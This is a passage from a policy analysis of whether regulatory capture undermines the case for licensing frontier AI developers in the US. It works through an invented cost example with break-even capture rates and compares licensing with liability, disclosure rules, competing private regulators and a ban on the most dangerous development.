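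After releasing the model, Alder has to report serious incidents and keep its safeguards working. If the authority ignores a clear breach, the advocate can demand a written explanation and a state can bring its own case. It would be harder to challenge an official who decided that a series of small failures was not yet a breach. The authority could examine those failures again at Alder's next application, but by then millions of people might be using the model.

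## Whether the risk of capture defeats the case for licensing

Even a carefully designed authority could give in to the developers it licensed. Some critics conclude that Congress shouldn't create one. Put in full, their argument runs as follows:

1. The leading developers would probably capture a licensing authority.
2. A captured authority would be worse than none.
3. No affordable design would change either fact.
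4. So Congress should not license frontier AI.

Londoño comes close to this position when he predicts that an agency with the power to approve models would probably lead to capture, political favouritism and legal uncertainty.

### How common is capture?

A list of failures can't show that capture is probable. Investigators examined the FAA's dealings with Boeing, and bank regulators' conduct before the 2008 financial crisis, because something had gone badly wrong. Suppose industry has captured ten out of 100 agencies, and that over a decade each captured agency has a 50% chance of a public disaster while each of the others has a 5% chance. On average, there would be five disasters at captured agencies and 4.5 at the rest. About half of the disasters would involve capture, even though 90% of agencies are free of it.

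Supporters of licensing also choose their examples selectively. An October 2026 article in Common Dreams cites medicines, aviation and nuclear power as industries that licensing made safer without destroying them. Some capture also raises prices without causing a disaster, as it did with airline fares under the Civil Aeronautics Board, and can go unnoticed for years.

Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, but they base this on informed judgement, not a count of cases. Carpenter admits in ProMarket that there are no agreed measurements or warning signs for identifying capture. He suggests an executive order that sets clear criteria for scoring agencies regularly.

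Even a reliable average rate of capture would probably understate the risk for AI. Dickinson, citing work by Thomas Metcalf, says capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Frontier AI meets all three conditions.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, uses broadcast licensing as a warning in *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024). Broadcast licences were originally meant to promote competition and a diversity of voices as well as to prevent interference. Wheeler says the industry got these expectations weakened or removed, until the licences mainly protected the companies that held them. However, a broadcast licence has to exclude somebody because two radio stations can't share a frequency in the same place, whereas an AI authority could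 license every developer whose model was safe enough. Despite his warning, Wheeler wants a new federal agency to set and enforce standards for AI.

### Would a captured authority be worse than none?

An authority that approved every model would leave the public about as exposed as before, while developers still paid for the paperwork. It could also make people careless. A hospital, for example, might connect a licensed model to its computers without doing its own tests. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that a government certificate would give a false sense of security, because developers can't predict all of their own models' failures.

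An authority that tested models properly but shut out new competitors would do a different kind of harm, because customers would still be safer but would pay more. To limit this harm, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposes a separate power to stop licensed companies from abusing their dominance. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that regulators might try to preserve bottlenecks in AI development because they make the industry easier to supervise. That could concentrate the industry further and give companies more to gain from political favours.

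An invented example shows how much these differences matter. Suppose that without a licence there is a 1% chance each year of an AI disaster costing $1 trillion, so the expected loss is $10 billion a year. An honest authority would halve the risk, saving $5 billion, and would cost $1 billion in staff, paperwork and delays. The public would gain $4 billion a year. If developers captured the authority, the result would depend on the form of capture:

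- Lenient capture prevents no disasters but still costs $1 billion, so the public loses $1 billion.
- Exclusionary capture still halves the risk, but weaker competition costs customers another $3 billion. The public gains $1 billion.
- If the authority is both lenient and exclusionary, the public loses $4 billion.

If the public gains G from an honest authority and loses L from a captured one, the licence breaks even when the probability of capture is G/(G + L). For lenient capture, this is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. The table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger risk of disaster.

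| Form of capture | 0.4% yearly risk | 1% yearly risk | 5% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 50% | 80% | 96% |
| Exclusionary | 33% | Always worth having | Always worth having |
| Both | 20% | 50% | 86% |

The argument against licensing is therefore incomplete, because a licence can be worth having even if the authority would probably be captured and a captured authority would be worse than none. Suppose the yearly risk is 1% and the chance of lenient capture is 60%. The licence would then have a 40% chance of gaining $4 billion a year and a 60% chance of losing $1 billion a year, for an average gain of $1 billion a year.

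A yearly risk of 1% adds up to about 25% over 29 years. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, though he may have meant something much worse than a $1 trillion loss. If the yearly risk were 0.2%, even an honest authority would save only as much as it cost.

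The answer also depends on the authority's cost and on whether lenient capture raises the risk. Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) points out that the FAA takes five to nine years to review the safety of a new aircraft, whereas developing an AI model often takes only months. If slow reviews raised the authority's cost to $5 billion a year, then at a 1% risk an honest authority would only break even. If lenient capture created a false sense of security that raised the risk by a tenth, the break-even rate would fall from 80% to 67%.

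Overriding state laws could matter more. Suppose those laws already prevent $2 billion of expected losses a year, and the federal licence replaces them. The public would then gain only $2 billion a year from an honest authority and lose $3 billion a year from a lenient one, so the break-even rate would be 40%.

The authority's running costs and the higher prices would hardly matter compared with a disaster that killed most of humanity. Licensing would be worth having unless a captured authority would probably make such a disaster more likely, for example by replacing better safeguards or persuading people to trust a dangerous model.

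### Is having no regulator neutral?

Comparing a licensing authority with "none" is also misleading because the government already restricts models informally. Londoño considers this improvised system worse than formal licensing and wants Congress to replace it with a statute.

Some critics go further and say that the lack of a regulator is a result of industry influence. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2025) reports that AI companies and their investors spent heavily on lobbying while promoting the argument that different state laws would slow innovation. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) notes that Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. If such lobbying kept Congress from acting when action would have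 served the public interest, it would be corrosive capture of the legislature.

The companies' efforts are easier to document than their effect. Congress fails to pass most bills, including many that no powerful industry opposes. Ramzanali and Lenhart trace the lack of technology law partly to a distrust of regulation that spread through both parties from the late 1970s. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". He might therefore oppose regulation even without lobbying. Some leading developers have also asked for regulation. Industry pressure may well have decided particular fights, but nobody has shown that it explains why there is no federal regulator.

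If the critics are right, opponents of licensing can't assume that refusing to create an authority would keep industry influence out of AI policy. But an industry with enough influence to block the creation of a regulator might also be able to capture one.

### Can a better design change the answer?

Safeguards can preserve the case for licensing without eliminating capture. If the break-even rate is 50% and the expected rate is 60%, a design that lowers the expected rate to 45% is enough. Gujarat's reforms cut false reports by about 80%, so large improvements are possible in at least one kind of inspection. The in-house testing in the earlier package would cost $150 million a year, well within the $1 billion in this example.

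Moss and Carpenter list other measures, such as involving state officials when federal agencies write rules. They also mention a proposal for the White House's regulatory review office to examine agencies' failures to act as well as their actions. Such reviews could expose a licensing authority that ignored a dangerous model, but they would also give the president another way to pressure the authority.

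A more serious difficulty is that Congress has to pass the safeguards, and the developers lobby Congress too. In negotiations, an AI bill could lose its public advocate and testing budget but keep a clause overriding state laws. The Dodd-Frank Act lost its plan for assigning credit rating agencies in negotiations. Supporters of licensing should therefore be willing to vote against a bill that has lost the safeguards they were counting on.

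Capture is a good reason to reject a bill like that, but not every licensing scheme, because the harm from capture depends on the authority's powers, the laws it replaces and the size of the risk. Opponents can still reasonably ask whether some other policy would achieve more with less danger of capture.

### Liability and disclosure

Courts are harder for a company to capture than an agency, because the judge and jury change from case to case, but companies can still lobby legislatures to limit liability. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball notes that many states have capped some kinds of damages and given companies a defence if their products met federal standards. If AI developers had this defence, a captured licensing authority would weaken liability as well.

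Ball also doubts that liability is a good way to govern frontier AI. Only about half of the money awarded in American injury lawsuits reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85% under a federal compensation scheme for vaccine injuries. Most cases are settled or dismissed, so they set few precedents. He adds that a telephone company is not liable when a criminal uses its network for fraud. But Ball acknowledges that many such industries are among the most heavily regulated in America, so the comparison supports regulation as much as it undermines liability.

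Liability is weakest against the worst disasters, which nobody could pay for afterwards, as the Common Dreams article points out. Liability may still make developers more careful about smaller harms.

Disclosure duties give officials less power to abuse than licensing does. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies rather than individual models, starting perhaps with those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, which would exempt small competitors. At a minimum, the regulated companies might have to report on dangerous abilities and the tests they had run, both regularly and before any major decision that could cause severe harm. Officials would not have to decide whether a model was new, so Alder, the imaginary leading developer, could not avoid scrutiny by calling a new model a small upgrade.

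Officials could still ignore the reports, and Alder would decide much of what went into them. Ball and Ramakrishnan also concede that the rule would miss smaller companies if dangerous abilities spread beyond the frontier. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that a hostile government could take over a reporting system that companies had built voluntarily. Congress could also use the same spending threshold to decide which companies needed a licence, so disclosure is not entirely separate from licensing.

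In the invented example, suppose disclosure prevents a tenth of the risk at a cost of $100 million a year. At a 1% yearly risk, it gains the public $900 million. A licence now has to gain more than that to be the better choice, so its break-even rate for lenient capture falls from 80% to 62%. But the risk of capture should be counted for disclosure too. If disclosure had a 50% chance of being captured and prevented nothing when it was, its expected gain would be only $400 million, and the licence's break-even rate would rise to 72%.

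### Competing private regulators

Ball's own proposal builds on *Regulatory Markets*, a 2023 paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Under their plan, companies would have to choose a government-licensed private regulator but could switch to another. Ball would make participation voluntary. A developer that joined would be audited yearly and, in return, be protected from injury lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

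Developers would have reason to choose the most lenient regulator, just as Gujarat's plants had reason to choose lenient auditors. Ball's answer is a collective penalty, in which all of a regulator's clients would lose their protection if a government commission revoked its licence for negligence. Birch would then have a reason to avoid a regulator that was careless with Alder. However, if every leading developer had chosen the same regulator, revoking its licence would expose all of them to lawsuits, and the commission might hesitate.

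Private regulators would also need staff who understood frontier AI. Ball suggests making these staff sell their shares and limiting how many could come from the industry. An AI authority would need similar rules, so independent experts would be hard to find with or without competition between regulators. Competition does let a developer leave a regulator that is slow or politically hostile, which would be impossible with a single authority, but a developer could also leave a regulator for being strict.

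### A ban on the most dangerous development

Instead of licensing the most dangerous kinds of development, Congress could ban them. Examples include building superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the process that produces better AI. If nobody could get permission, no developer could gain an advantage by getting it before its rivals. But the public would lose any benefits of the banned work, so a ban makes most sense for development that is too dangerous to allow under any conditions.

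A ban would also need a workable definition. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) asks whether a ban would cover a coding agent that improves the software used for training, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. Lorica is sceptical of new regulation, but supporters of a ban would have to answer the same questions. If the law banned AI research without human direction, Alder could have an employee approve each experiment with a click, and a friendly official might accept that as direction.

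Enforcing a ban would also require inspectors to find out what was happening inside the companies, and they would need much the same expertise as a licensing authority's staff. Developers would have fewer decisions to influence, but each ruling that an activity fell outside the ban could be worth a great deal to the company involved.
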